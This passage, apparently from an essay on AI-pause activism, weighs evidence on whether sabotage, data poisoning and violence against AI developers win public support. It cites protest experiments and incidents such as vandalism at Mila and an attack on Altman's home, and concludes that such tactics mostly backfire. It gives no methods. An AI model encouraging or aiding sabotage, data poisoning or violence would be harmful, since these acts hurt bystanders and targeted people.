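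There is less reason to think that sabotage works by changing public opinion. In the experiments that involved property damage, participants knew who had done it and why. A secret saboteur leaves the victim to explain the attack, as the vandals at Mila in Montreal did. Data poisoning also harms bystanders, who have more reason to resent the activists than to join them. Saboteurs would have to rely on the damage itself to slow development, and there is little sign that the damage has done so.

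The experiments could mislead activists most about violence. Simpson and colleagues found that a group whose members threw stones at employees' cars made a peaceful group more popular, which somebody could read as a reason to attack. But the participants were reading about invented groups, so no victim appeared on television, no politician blamed the peaceful group, and no government responded with new laws. Wasow's study includes real voters and politicians, and it found that violence helped the other side win. It concerned riots in many cities, so a single firebombing would probably move far fewer votes. Even so, after the attack on Altman's home, PauseAI had to answer for the accused man's old forum messages.
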